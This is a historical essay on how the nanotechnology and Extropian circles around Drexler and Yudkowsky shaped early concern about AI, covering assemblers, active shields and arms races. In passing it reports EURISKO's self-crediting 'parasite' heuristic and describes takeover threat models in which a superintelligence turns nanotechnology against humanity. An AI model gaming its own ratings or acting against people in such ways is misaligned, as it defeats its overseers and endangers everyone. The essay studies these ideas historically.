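# How nanotechnology-risk circles shaped early concern about AI

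## The groups, the period and the basic ideas

Some of the first people to work on the dangers of artificial intelligence came from a small network that had formed around molecular nanotechnology, the proposed ability to build objects atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. Its members discussed the technology from the mid-1980s into the early 2000s. They expected it to bring wealth and very long lives, but some also thought it could kill everyone. Several argued that a friendly superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability in almost every field, had to arrive first to keep nanotechnology under control. Within about a decade, some of the same writers had come to fear that a superintelligence would use nanotechnology against humanity.

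The network was small but close to the beginnings of AI safety as a field. *Timeline of AI safety* says that AI safety organisations first appeared between 2000 and 2012, and closely links the work of those years to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. These connections do not show who took which ideas from whom, which is harder to establish.

### The basic ideas

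The physicist Richard Feynman raised the possibility of building at the atomic scale in an after-dinner address in 1959. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2005 essay *A history of transhumanist thought*, the first book-length treatment was *Engines of Creation* (1986) by the American engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler published a more technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992.

Drexler's scheme depends on the assembler, a hypothetical molecular machine that would position individual atoms to build a wide range of structures, including copies of itself. *What is transhumanism* (2013), an unsigned blog repost of what looks like an older essay, says an assembler could make almost any chemically possible arrangement of matter from a detailed specification. The essay treats the living cell as proof that a limited version is possible, since a cell copies itself and makes a broad range of proteins.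 According to the essay, evolution has mostly confined cells to non-rigid carbon structures, and an engineer designing from scratch would be far less constrained.

Bostrom wrote that mature nanotechnology might turn coal into diamonds and sand into supercomputers, abolish most disease and ageing, revive people whom cryonics companies had frozen after death, and rapidly create vast arsenals.

It is still disputed whether any of this can work. Governments and companies now spend billions on research called nanotechnology, but little of it resembles Drexler's proposal, and the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley argued that non-biological assemblers are impossible. Bostrom replied in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning. But Bostrom was active in the movement whose history he was writing, and the lack of a refutation doesn't show that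 an assembler can be built. For the history of ideas, the belief matters more than the chemistry, because the people in this network reasoned from the premise that assemblers were probably coming.

A replicator is any machine or organism that makes copies of itself, and replicators multiply by doubling. Ten doublings turn one machine into about a thousand, and thirty turn it into about a billion. A factory that grew this way could make goods very cheaply. Grey goo is the scenario in which the same growth escapes control and runaway replicators consume the biosphere, which could happen by accident. Nanowar, the Extropians' word for war fought with nanotechnological weapons, is deliberate. It requires only a government or group willing to use fast, cheap manufacturing to make weapons, not replicators that can survive in the wild. The difference matters because safety rules for engineers can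 help prevent accidents but do very little to stop a deliberate attack.

The word "Singularity" was used loosely at first. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technological progress, which seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The statistician I. J. Good made a more specific argument in 1965. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would design better machines than humans can. Those machines would design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the idea in a 1993 paper, which predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty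 years. In this literature the Singularity usually means the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that proponents expect to follow. Good wrote two decades before *Engines of Creation*, so the idea of machine intelligence that rapidly improves itself did not originate with the nanotechnologists, even if it later borrowed from them. Not every transhumanist accepted the idea of a Singularity. Bostrom described them as split between those who thought one likely and those who doubted that AI would ever bring such a sudden change.

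The engineering plan that goes with Good's argument is to build a seed AI, which starts below human level and repeatedly improves its own design. If the improvements compound quickly enough, the result is a hard takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within hours, days or weeks.

A computer might also come to hold a powerful mind that nobody had designed. An upload is a human mind copied from a brain and run on a computer. Bostrom described starting with a very detailed scan of a particular brain. Nanobots (microscopic robots) might take the brain apart to scan it, or researchers might feed thin slices of its tissue into powerful microscopes. From the scan, researchers would reconstruct the network of neurons, combine it with computational models of the different types of neuron, and emulate the whole structure on a powerful supercomputer. If it worked, memory and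 personality would carry over. Transhumanists often assumed that the original person would have survived the transfer, though not all agreed.

### The groups and their founders

Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year his book appeared. Bostrom describes its purpose as preparing the world for nanotechnology and working towards its safe implementation. It was unusual for a technology's own advocates to set up an organisation to work on its safety while the technology existed only on paper.

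The Extropians were more optimistic at the start. Their founder, Max More, had changed his name from Max O'Connor to express constant improvement. The Observer (1995) reported that while studying at Oxford in the mid-1980s he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American cryonics company. He then went to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow. In 1988 the two launched *Extropy*, a magazine whose title they meant as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The first issue had a print run of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*.

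Krieger, Forste and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, describe extropians as people who advocate technologies that seem a little weird to everyone else, including cryonics, space development, artificial intelligence and "smart drugs". The group's early principles included boundless expansion, dynamic optimism and spontaneous order, the last of which gave the movement a clear libertarian flavour. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, listed the magazine's subjects for prospective members and put nanotechnology in a final catch-all item with artificial wombs, machine intelligence and the abolition of income tax. None of the listed subjects concerned the dangers of these technologies, but danger did come up on the mailing list. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a recent account of the archived discussions, expresses surprise that in 1996 list members had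 already covered so much of the present argument about AI and existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential).

Sources disagree on when the Extropy Institute, the movement's formal organisation, was founded. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, says it grew out of the magazine in 1992, and Bostrom gives the same year. But the institute's closing letter, *Next Steps*, says More and Bell formed it in 1990. History News Network's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) also gives 1990, but only by quoting the letter, so it adds no independent support. The 1992 date looks safer because More gave it within five years of the event, in an announcement that also described the institute's legal status. The 1990 date may refer to some informal start.

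The mailing list dates from 1991. More (1996) recalled that Perry Metzger started it and very soon turned it over. Bostrom thought the list was perhaps the most important thing the institute ran. It also drew people who liked the discussion but did not tend to join groups, so "Extropian" is an imprecise label. *A double feature* counts Drexler, Bostrom and Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, among the prominent members, but the institute's announcements also list Drexler and Minsky as invited keynote speakers, which is a much weaker tie than membership.

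Robin Hanson, an economist who started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, was a regular in the mid-1990s. Bostrom also took part. In early 1998 he and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make transhumanism more academically respectable. Bostrom later worked at Oxford, where he wrote about superintelligence and threats to human survival.

On 1 September 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then nineteen, asked the list who had founded the two institutes, where their early money had come from and how they had become non-profits (Yudkowsky 1999, *History of ExI and Foresight?*). He added that readers could surely guess why he was asking. On 27 July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel). The institute later became the Machine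 Intelligence Research Institute, one of the best-known critics of AI development, but it was founded to build AI. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes the purpose declared on its tax form: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals reliably benefit humanity.

Yudkowsky also ran SL4, an early-2000s mailing list for people who already took the Singularity seriously. The name stands for "shock level four", the top level of his scale of how startling people find ideas about the future. He put nanotechnology at level three.

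Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to study how molecular manufacturing would affect economies, armies and governments, and which policies might contain its risks. By then the Singularity Institute was two years old. Worry about nanotechnology and worry about AI coexisted for some years, with different organisations devoted to each, so the first did not simply turn into the second.

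### From cure to threat

AI first appears in this literature as a remedy for the dangers of nanotechnology and later as the most feared user of nanotechnology. The rest of the argument changed surprisingly little. A machine that can outthink every human engineer could design defences against hostile replicators faster than an attacker could design the replicators, but it could also design the replicators itself. Whether one sees it as a remedy or a threat depends on the goals one expects it to have, and on how confident one is that its builders can choose them.

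Yudkowsky is the clearest example of this change. The Singularity Institute changed its original mission in 2007, and *Timeline of AI safety* describes the overall shift as one from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) recalls Yudkowsky as a former "evangelist" for AI who radically changed his mind. The article's writer says he belongs to the hardline pro-AI camp, so the word deserves some caution, but the institute's 2000 mission supports it, as does the signature on Yudkowsky's 1999 emails, which included the phrase "Heading for Singularity". In January 2026 he met More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all old list regulars, for an online debate. He argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it could use their atoms for something else. More stressed the opposite risk, that without advanced AI everyone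 now alive will die of old age.

The fear of machines is older than the nanotechnology circles. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would eventually supplant humans as the dominant form of life, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a warning about the consequences of automation in 1960. The circles may have added a physical means by which a mind in a computer could act on the world, and a reason for urgency. To show that they did, one has to trace how it happened in what people wrote at the time.

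### The surviving record

The mailing list, where much of the argument took place, is the most difficult source to work with. The books pose no difficulty, and the magazine poses little, because Deku-shrub, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, has pieced together most of its issues from 1988 to 1996.

Until 1996 the list was private, and subscribers needed a poster's permission to forward a message. In August of that year Freeman (1996), a subscriber, wrote that a public archive of the old list was unlikely because whoever published one would have to get permission from a great many people or be blamed by them. He concluded that anything of value there was "essentially lost". In his reply, More said the list had been private partly so that people could speak without their employers finding out, and he suggested that old subscribers repost whatever they thought especially valuable.

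The early archives of the Extropians list were not lost after all. In June 1999 another member, Harvey Newstrom, remarked that nobody had archived the early days, and Yudkowsky (1999) responded in capital letters, comparing the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999) told him to relax, saying that he had practically all of it, from the beginning in 1991 or 1992, and believed that at least a couple of others did too. But these copies are private, so historians cannot read them. The years without a public archive include those of Vinge's 1993 paper and the first two Extropian conferences, in 1994 and 1995. Some fragments are public, such as the list statistics that Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, forwarded to the Cypherpunks, a neighbouring list on cryptography, but there are far too few to show who first argued what. An idea that appears in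 a public post of 1996 or 1997 had entered the discussion by then, but it may be several years older.

From mid-1996 the difficulty is too much material rather than too little. *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list*, a LessWrong post introducing a search tool for the archive, counts about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors, and about 256,000 messages once the successor list is included. The old list ran into technical trouble before members rebuilt it on a new platform, and there is a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives. The gap falls in the early 2000s, when the Singularity Institute was new.

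Later recollections fill some of the gaps, but they need checking. In a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, More wrote that most of current transhumanism grew from the Extropians, which is at least arguable, and that Hal Finney and several other Extropians created Bitcoin, which nobody has established. *A double feature* describes three of them only as likely candidates. Participants can even be unsure whether an idea was theirs. The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips because it has no other goal, is probably the best-known thought experiment in AI risk. *Timeline of AI safety* credits a 2003 paper by Bostrom with introducing it, but Mindplex reported that at the 2026 reunion Sandberg and Yudkowsky each said he himself might have originated it.

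## Drexler's 1986 case that nanotechnology and AI would arrive together

Much of the early list discussion is unavailable, but Drexler published his argument in 1986 in *Engines of Creation*. He followed his chapter on self-replicating assemblers with one on thinking machines, and argued that each technology would speed up the other. AI systems able to do engineering would help people build the first assembler sooner. Assemblers would then build computers on which those systems could think about a million times faster than a human brain.

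Drexler's idea developed in close contact with AI research. Baum (2003) writes in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* that Drexler was then a research affiliate of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Minsky, of the same laboratory, wrote the book's foreword, and the chapter on AI draws on him and on two Stanford researchers, Douglas Lenat and John McCarthy. AI researchers therefore shaped a good part of how nanotechnologists understood AI before nanotechnologists influenced AI safety.

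### Design ahead

With most inventions, a crude working device comes first, and years of product development follow. Drexler expected assemblers to reverse this order. Engineers would "design ahead", designing products before the tools to build them existed.

He thought this was possible because the science was already in place. In Leonardo da Vinci's time, people knew nothing of molecules and very little about electricity, so a radio would have baffled them. The basic laws of ordinary matter now seem well understood, and engineers can use them to simulate machines that nobody can yet build. The simulations need not be perfect, because an engineer can leave a margin for error and prepare alternatives in case one design fails.

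Drexler argued similarly that designers of new proteins don't have to understand every natural one. They can use only chains whose folding is easy to predict, which is a much smaller problem. Biochemists in the 1980s could not predict how a natural protein chain would fold, and some of them despaired of designing new ones.

Drexler argued that design ahead would make the first assembler's effects sudden. By the time an assembler was close and seriously funded, he expected software for designing molecular machines to be common, with companies and governments competing to use it. They would already have designs for many products, including a better second generation of assemblers. Because an assembler is a general tool, the first working one would open the way to all these designs at once. "Years of quiet design progress may well erupt into hardware with unprecedented suddenness," he wrote.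 A rival who had seen only the hardware would have had little warning, and the side with the best designs could gain a very large lead. Drexler thought people's survival might depend on what they had designed in advance.

All this depends on complicated machines working when first built, or soon after, and the best evidence on that point is mixed. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the book's anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) welcomed a review of his technical work by a committee of the US National Research Council as a milestone on the way back to realism. By his account, the committee concluded that properties such as error rates, speed and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". That lack of confidence is a serious problem for design ahead. If engineers cannot confidently predict how often a machine will make mistakes, they will have to build it to find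 out, which would make the sudden event more gradual.

### Machines that design machines

Drexler divided AI into two sorts. "Technical AI" deals with the physical world and leads towards automated engineering, in which machines do the design work. "Social AI" deals with human minds and leads towards programs that could pass for a person in conversation. He expected technical AI to matter more in the race to build assemblers, and he thought it might also be easier, since a machine that imitates a person needs human knowledge and habits of thought as well as intelligence. A machine could therefore transform engineering or warfare without being what most people would call a mind.

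Chip designers had once needed months to lay out a circuit. By the mid-1980s, they could often give the job to a program that turned a description of what the chip should do into a detailed design. These programs did not learn from one job to the next. Drexler's main example of a program that did was EURISKO, which Lenat and others developed at Stanford.

EURISKO worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some suggested topics to explore, some suggested how to explore them, and others looked for patterns in the results, proposed new heuristics and rated the old ones. In 1981 Lenat entered the program in the national tournament of Traveller TCS, a futuristic naval war game with two hundred pages of rules. He gave it the rules and a program that simulated battles between two fleets. EURISKO spent the night designing fleets and testing them against each other, and in the morning Lenat threw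 out the poor designs and helped the program along. Their odd-looking fleet won every round. They won again in 1982 under changed rules, and in 1983 the sponsors told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered and won a third time.

The EURISKO story supports Drexler's case less than he wanted. Lenat credited about 60 percent of the result to himself. EURISKO also had a simulator that could score any fleet with little computation, under complete written rules. Drexler's forecast for molecular machines requires a comparable simulator of molecules, accurate enough that designs that succeed in simulation also work in the laboratory. He knew that the AI of his day was limited, and he described most of what companies were selling as "a crude distillate of the skills of experts".

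From there he extrapolated in stages. At first an engineer would sketch a design and the machine would refine and test it. Later the engineer would only propose increasingly general goals and choose among the solutions. Eventually software would produce bold new designs without help. Automated engineering would thus bring the assembler breakthrough forward and enlarge the stock of designs ready when it came.

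### Computers built by assemblers

Drexler also argued that assemblers would advance AI. He began by comparing the speed of brains and electronics. Nerve signals travel at less than a hundred metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, respond in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches were already a hundred million times faster. Taking the smaller of these two ratios as the limit, he estimated that a brainlike electronic device would run about a million times faster than a brain. Assemblers could also make the device very small, which would shorten the distances signals travel and raise the figure above ten million, if engineers could keep it cool.

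He then described a cautious version, a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, cooled by water running through it. It would draw fifteen megawatts and do a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds. That rate is consistent with a millionfold speedup, which would turn ten seconds into about 2,800 hours of thought, close to the 2,920 hours in a year of eight-hour days. In an hour the machine would do roughly 360 years of work. Drexler added McCarthy's remark that if one such mind can fit in a metal skull, ten thousand cooperating minds can fit in a building.

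Experiments would slow these machines down, but less than one might expect. Engineers have to test metal parts because tiny cracks and processing details affect them in ways that are hard to calculate. Assemblers would make parts to exact specifications, so calculation could replace many of the tests. For the rest, assemblers would build the apparatus in minutes and could run a million experiments at once.

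Drexler's comparison of the speeds of switches and wires, which he admitted was crude, does not show that anyone can make the machine think. He was also less sure of AI than of assemblers. He thought that protein design already offered a path to assemblers, but that programming real intelligence would "require new science" and was "beyond firm projection".

Drexler got around this difficulty by making AI depend on nanotechnology. He argued that molecular machines the size of viruses could map a brain cell by cell, and that engineers could then build artificial neurons and connect them in the same pattern without understanding how the pattern produced thought. If he was right, anyone who believes in assemblers has to take AI seriously too, however badly AI programming is going. The weak point is that engineers would have to know which features of a neuron matter before they could copy them.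 Drexler's assurance that neurons "seem simple enough" for an engineer to imitate is a guess about biology.

The two halves form a loop in which automated engineering speeds the development of the first assembler, assemblers build faster computers, and those computers do faster engineering. Good's 1965 intelligence explosion was also a loop, but in his the machine improves by designing a more intelligent successor. Drexler's loop passes through physical manufacturing, and most of the gain comes from speed and numbers. Drexler also expected the loop to end, with many fields quickly reaching the limits set by natural law and then halting on a "lofty plateau".

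### The replication arithmetic

Drexler's assembler had to be able to copy itself, because a single one would be too slow to be useful. He imagined an assembler of about a million atoms, a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A mechanical tape would direct the arm, and conveyors would bring it molecules. A complete replicator would need several such arms, devices to read the tape and process chemicals, and a simple computer of roughly 100 million atoms. He put the total below 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to be safe. If the machine placed a million atoms per second, about the rate at which a fast enzyme handles molecules, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Bacteria take about as long under good conditions.

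Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough time for 36 rounds of copying. If only the first machine makes copies, there are 36 new ones at the end. If every copy also makes copies, the number doubles in each round:

2³⁶ = 68,719,476,736

Drexler's figure of "over 68 billion" is therefore correct, and it rounds to 69 billion.

He added that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. Both claims are correct if the atoms are mostly carbon, since reaching a ton would take about 18 hours and reaching the Earth's mass about 38. He wrote that they would exceed the mass of the Sun and all the planets in another four hours, but this would take about five, because the Sun has about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth and matching it takes a little over 18 more doublings. The error doesn't affect the argument, and Drexler himself said that the bottle of chemicals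 would run dry long before then. The example shows how fast unrestrained doubling is, but not that a replicator could feed itself outside the bottle, which grey goo requires.

The same arithmetic explains the economic promise. A ton of replicators that can copy itself in 1,000 seconds can make a ton of something else in about the same time. Drexler described assemblers building a rocket engine in a vat in less than a day, with almost no human attention. The engine would have less than a tenth of the mass of a metal one. He wrote that, with correct design, an assembler system and a replicator would differ only in their programming, so a country that had assemblers for manufacturing would also have most of what it needed for a replicator weapon.

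By 2006 Drexler had concluded that "there is simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines," because further study had convinced him that desktop factories would be simpler and more efficient. These factories could still multiply. He estimated that a ten-kilogram factory could make ten kilograms of products, including more factories, in hours or less. If each one took five hours to make another, a single factory could become a billion in a little over six days, given enough raw material. This change in design therefore makes an accident with runaway machines much less likely, but hardly reduces the danger of a sudden arms build-up.

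### Smalley's objection

All of these forecasts fail if assemblers cannot work, and Smalley argued that they cannot. According to the subtitle of his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive. Smalley objected that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many "fingers" to control them, and the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied, in the 2003 exchange that Baum introduced, that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would hold whole reactive molecules and position them to react, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay in place because they were bonded to their neighbours. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction. He argued that precise control takes something like an enzyme, and that enzymes need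 water, in which nobody can make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said that conveyors and positioning devices could replace the liquid, and that engineers would choose suitable reactions. Smalley thought the list of such reactions would be "very, very short".

Smalley's first objection is the weaker one. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later defence of assemblers, points out that the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins, assembles precise molecules despite the supposed problems of fat and sticky fingers. But the ribosome works in water and makes proteins, so it does not answer the objection about steel and silicon. In a 2004 letter, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he knew of no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water. That is only Drexler's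 report of what he had heard, and it leaves open how many useful reactions an assembler could carry out. Only laboratory work can answer that question, and neither man had an experiment that did.

### AI as a danger in 1986

Drexler opened chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", by writing that replicating assemblers and thinking machines "pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth". Six chapters earlier, he had warned that advanced AI systems "could maneuver people out of existence". But he also saw AI as a possible protector, and in one paragraph he said that aggressors could use it for conquest and defenders could use it to keep the peace. The claim that nanotechnologists first saw AI as a protector and only later as a threat is therefore too simple. Particular writers later changed how much weight they gave to each possibility.

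Drexler warned that technical AI could upset the military balance by giving one side a sudden, massive lead. Social AI could do harm through persuasion, and he asked readers to consider the damage that terrorists and demagogues had done with merely human intelligence. He also warned of a system with both kinds of ability, which he called a "genie machine". If it controlled energy, materials and assemblers, it would produce whatever people asked for. He thought Arabian legend was reason enough to take that danger seriously.

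The genie resembles the AI that people later worried about, since it is a powerful mind that can use assemblers. But people have given it the assemblers, and the trouble in the legends usually begins with a foolish wish. In his chapter on thinking machines, Drexler did not describe an AI that acquires assemblers on its own to pursue a goal nobody meant to give it.

Minsky's foreword is much calmer. He imagined people assembling trillions of microscopic processors into intelligent machines, and he compared the possible effects of AI on human thought to those of language and writing. He said that the new technologies bore on "peace or war", but he did not single out AI as a danger. He was more worried about forecasting. He wrote that a long chain of predictions is like a tall, slender tower, and he praised Drexler for supporting each step in several ways. Drexler's two routes to AI are an example,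 since copying the brain might succeed where programming failed. Design ahead has less support, because every version of it needs reliable simulations.

Drexler did not think that people could avoid the danger by refusing to build AI. If one country stopped, others would take the lead, and as computers grew cheaper the work could continue in secret. He thought only an immensely powerful world state could stop it for good, and he found the prospect of such a state terrifying too. So he needed to explain how people could trust the machines.

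Part of Drexler's answer was that engineers would stay in charge. They would set the goals, the machine would propose designs, and they would test these in simulation before choosing. EURISKO had already shown why such checks were needed. One of its heuristics reached the highest possible rating without doing anything useful, because it credited itself with helping to discover every valuable new conjecture. Drexler called such heuristics parasites and reported that Lenat had added other heuristics to remove them. Researchers now treat this kind of behavior as a central problem in AI safety, but Drexler presented it as a fault that a good programmer could fix.

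Human checking also becomes harder at the speeds he predicted. A machine that does a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds would do 2,880 years of work during a human reviewer's eight-hour day, so the reviewer would have to rely on other machines. Drexler accepted this, and wrote that AI systems "could even help us control AI itself". This is reasonable, but it requires at least one system that people already have good reason to trust. Redundancy, which he offered in 2003 as part of the answer to failing parts in a nanofactory, helps when components fail independently, but much less when every copy of a machine has the same bad goal.

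He put more faith in preparation. In 1986 he wrote that it was not too soon to start developing institutions that could deal with these questions. He left his main proposals to chapter 12, where he argued for a leading force of trustworthy developers to develop the technology first, and for active shields, which are defensive machines set up before dangerous replicators appear.

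## Active shields and the idea of a single global protector

Drexler's plan for surviving nanotechnology depends on who builds assemblers first. In *Engines of Creation*, he called the first builder the "leading force" and expected one government or a group of governments to control it. He hoped it would be the democracies, which in 1986 led the world in software and biotechnology. They would keep assemblers under tight control for as long as they could and use the time to build a defence against the replicators that others would eventually make.

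Drexler thought a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than an active shield able to stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. The shield would also consist of machines that only assemblers can build, so nobody could install it until the threat was already possible. Designing it in advance could shorten the delay between the threat and the defence, but not eliminate it.

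### Why Drexler wanted a lead

Drexler rejected national bans on both assemblers and AI because another country, possibly a more repressive one, would take the lead. A worldwide ban seemed more promising, but he saw no natural place to draw the line, because small steps lead from ordinary biochemistry to nanotechnology and from ordinary computing to AI. Inspectors would also find a microscopic replicator or a program on somebody's computer harder to detect than reactors and rare isotopes.

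He also rejected conquest. Stopping the research by force would require occupying rivals armed with nuclear weapons, and everyone would then have to trust the conqueror to give up its own research. He did not expect a balance of power to last either, since with fast replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Sharing the technology with the Soviet Union would keep the two sides equal, but he compared equal powers without a defence to two gunmen with their weapons drawn, either of whom could remove the threat by shooting first.

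The remaining option was a lead held by states that others had some reason to trust. Drexler wanted the lead to be comfortable, because people who fear losing a race may panic. He wanted the institutions in charge to be as open as their work allowed and to have aims that would be hard to change later. He also suggested inviting the Soviets to take part, which might reassure them a little even if they refused.

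The leading force could then gain time by offering "limited assemblers", which would make houses or computers but could not be reprogrammed by ordinary users. Researchers who needed more freedom would use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. Each would have a working space no wider than a human hair, and any attempt to break in would set off a charge that burned everything inside. The leading force might also destroy its records of how it had built the first crude assemblers. Drexler called these delaying tactics, because he expected the desire for power to drive others to build unrestricted assemblers eventually. He thought only detailed policing of the whole world could prevent that, and that such policing by anything like a modern government would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease".

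### What a shield would have to do

Drexler compared an active shield to the white blood cells of the immune system. It would have to cope with dangerous replicators of every kind, including ones an intelligent enemy had designed to defeat it. To develop it, he proposed a contest modelled on EURISKO's war game. Engineers, hobbyists and automated engineering systems would build attackers and defenders and set them against each other inside sealed laboratories. The best defences would go on to tests in Earthlike environments in space.

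A shield would have very little time to react. At Drexler's copying rate, replicators would grow from less than half a gram to a ton in six hours. Replicators in the wild would probably be slower, but the shield would still have to detect an outbreak while it was tiny, possibly in a place nobody was monitoring.

In *The Superswarm Option*, the novelist John Robert Marlow (2004) argued that no defending force could be brought to an outbreak in time, so defenders would have to be everywhere beforehand, in the air, in the oceans and deep underground. Because an attacker might destroy the nearest defenders before they could raise the alarm, he proposed that every defender keep transmitting an all-clear signal, and that its neighbours attack as soon as the signal weakened or stopped. Jamming the signal would also trigger this response, but forging it would not, so he added encryption and roving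 scouts that had to report physically at changing places. He claimed that a hostile swarm could not win, but he assumed that the defenders could recognise machines disguised as their own, which is a large part of the problem.

Marlow offered this "superswarm" as an alternative to active shields, which he called "seemingly suicidal" because he thought they needed an infallible non-human intelligence. But Drexler's comparison of active shields to white blood cells suggests something much closer to Marlow's proposal. Marlow acknowledged that if the whole swarm went wrong, it would begin destroying things everywhere at once, and nothing could stop it.

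Drexler's evidence that a shield could work came mostly from biology. After a billion years of competition, molecular machines still defend living things against viruses and bacteria. Defenders also fight on home ground, with prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge. These are fair reasons to think defence is not hopeless. But a species can survive the failure of millions of individual immune systems, whereas there is only one biosphere, and there may be no second chance if its shield fails.

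He also made the task easier by assuming weak attackers. He expected the leading force to have an overwhelming military advantage for a time and to use it to stop opponents from catching up. The shield would then face only what conspirators could gather in secret inside the territory it protected, not the resources of half a continent.

This is hard to reconcile with Drexler's reassurance that rivals would presumably see no advantage in attacking if the democracies were strong and did not threaten any government's control of its own territory. A government that fully controlled its territory could build assemblers there. The shield would therefore have to operate inside every country, whether or not its government agreed, or eventually face a rival with assemblers of its own. Drexler's defence works best if one power can overrule all the others, although he did not propose a world government.

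### Who would control it

Drexler's clearest account of control describes a missile defence in space. It would fire only at a massive flight of missiles and could not tell one side's missiles from the other's. Its builders could not use it to attack or to blockade space, and no general would give it daily orders. Other countries could inspect key parts of the design to check the limits on what it would do. He called this an active shield too, because it would protect without threatening.

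A thousand missiles in flight are easy to recognise and have no innocent purpose, but much the same molecular machinery could make a medicine or a weapon. A shield that acted early would therefore have to monitor what people were making and determine its purpose. People in these circles called automatic policing without human control "nanarchy". Nobody could correct the mistakes of such a system, and people would live under rules they could not change or appeal against, which could amount to tyranny even with no person in charge. Human control carries a different danger, because whoever commands the shield can rule everyone else.

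Drexler warned that a state could misuse the same hardware. Replicating assemblers could fill people's surroundings with tiny surveillance devices, and AI systems could listen to everyone. A state with both technologies would no longer need most of its people as workers, and he feared that a totalitarian one might kill them. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a much later Foresight Institute book chapter, points out that human soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders they think are wrong, whereas machines will carry out such orders unless someone builds in a way to refuse. It is quicker to deploy the machines without that safeguard.

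Drexler's answer was to rely on open institutions with checks and balances, and again on AI systems to check other AI systems. He also recommended "design diversity", in which several programmers solve the same problem independently and their programs vote on the result. Researchers at UCLA had shown that this could work in software. But the programmers could all share a wrong idea of what counts as a threat.

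### Whether the shield needed AI

Drexler expected AI to play a large part in designing his shield. He thought automated engineering would do a million years of human design work in one year. He hoped this would let the leading force explore the limits of what is possible thoroughly enough to build a shield against every physically possible threat.

In January 2001, a member of the Extropians list quoted Drexler's line about "a million-year lead in technology" to show how much his shields relied on AI. Another member, Michael Butler, replied on 13 January in *Active Shields/Paradox/Drexler on AI Shields* (Butler, 2001). He saw the point but was not certain that Drexler meant a million-year lead over the shield's targets. He pointed out that the rest of the shield's superiority lay in the number of its machines and how widely they were spread. He added that computing with nanomachines need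 not involve AI, and that AI need not be superintelligent, since "for some scenarios, smart enough is possibly much safer than too smart."

Drexler's text supports Butler's opponent on the meaning of the million-year lead. Drexler introduced the figure just after comparing how attackers and defenders develop their designs, so he does seem to have meant a lead over the attackers, which he expected AI to produce. But Butler was right to separate this from superintelligence. The AI Drexler described here is an engineering system that does most of its work before the shield is in place, and the machines that then stand guard might need no more intelligence than white blood cells.

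Butler thought people had to plan for superintelligence. He wrote that making people smarter and "raising" superintelligences well were both necessary. He was suspicious of AI enthusiasts who wanted to get rid of "all that lizard brain stuff", because doing so might also remove something important that mammals have.

A million-year lead lasts only while the attackers lack similar AI. A rival who gets the same system a year later could do the same million years of work in the following year. If engineering has by then reached the plateau that Drexler expected, the leader will have little to add while the rival catches up. The outcome would then depend on whether defence beats attack when both sides have the best designs that physics allows, which nobody knows.

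### Arms races and first strikes

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland doubted that any country would get a decisive lead. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a Foresight Institute conference, Gubrud (1997) pointed out that laboratories in many countries were already working on the early steps. Developing advanced nanotechnology a few years ahead of everyone else would cost a great deal more, and he did not expect any government to pay for that without an obvious threat. A country that did pay would have at most a few years to use its advantage. Its rivals would still have nuclear weapons, and he doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. He therefore expected several states to acquire advanced nanotechnology at about the same time.

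Gubrud argued that such a world would be much less stable than the nuclear one. Each rival would want to start building weapons first, because factories that copy themselves would turn a small head start into a large lead. Drexler's desktop factories would double in number every five hours, so a country that started a day early would have about 28 times as many as its rival for as long as both kept doubling. Shortages of raw material would eventually narrow the gap, but the war might be over before they did.

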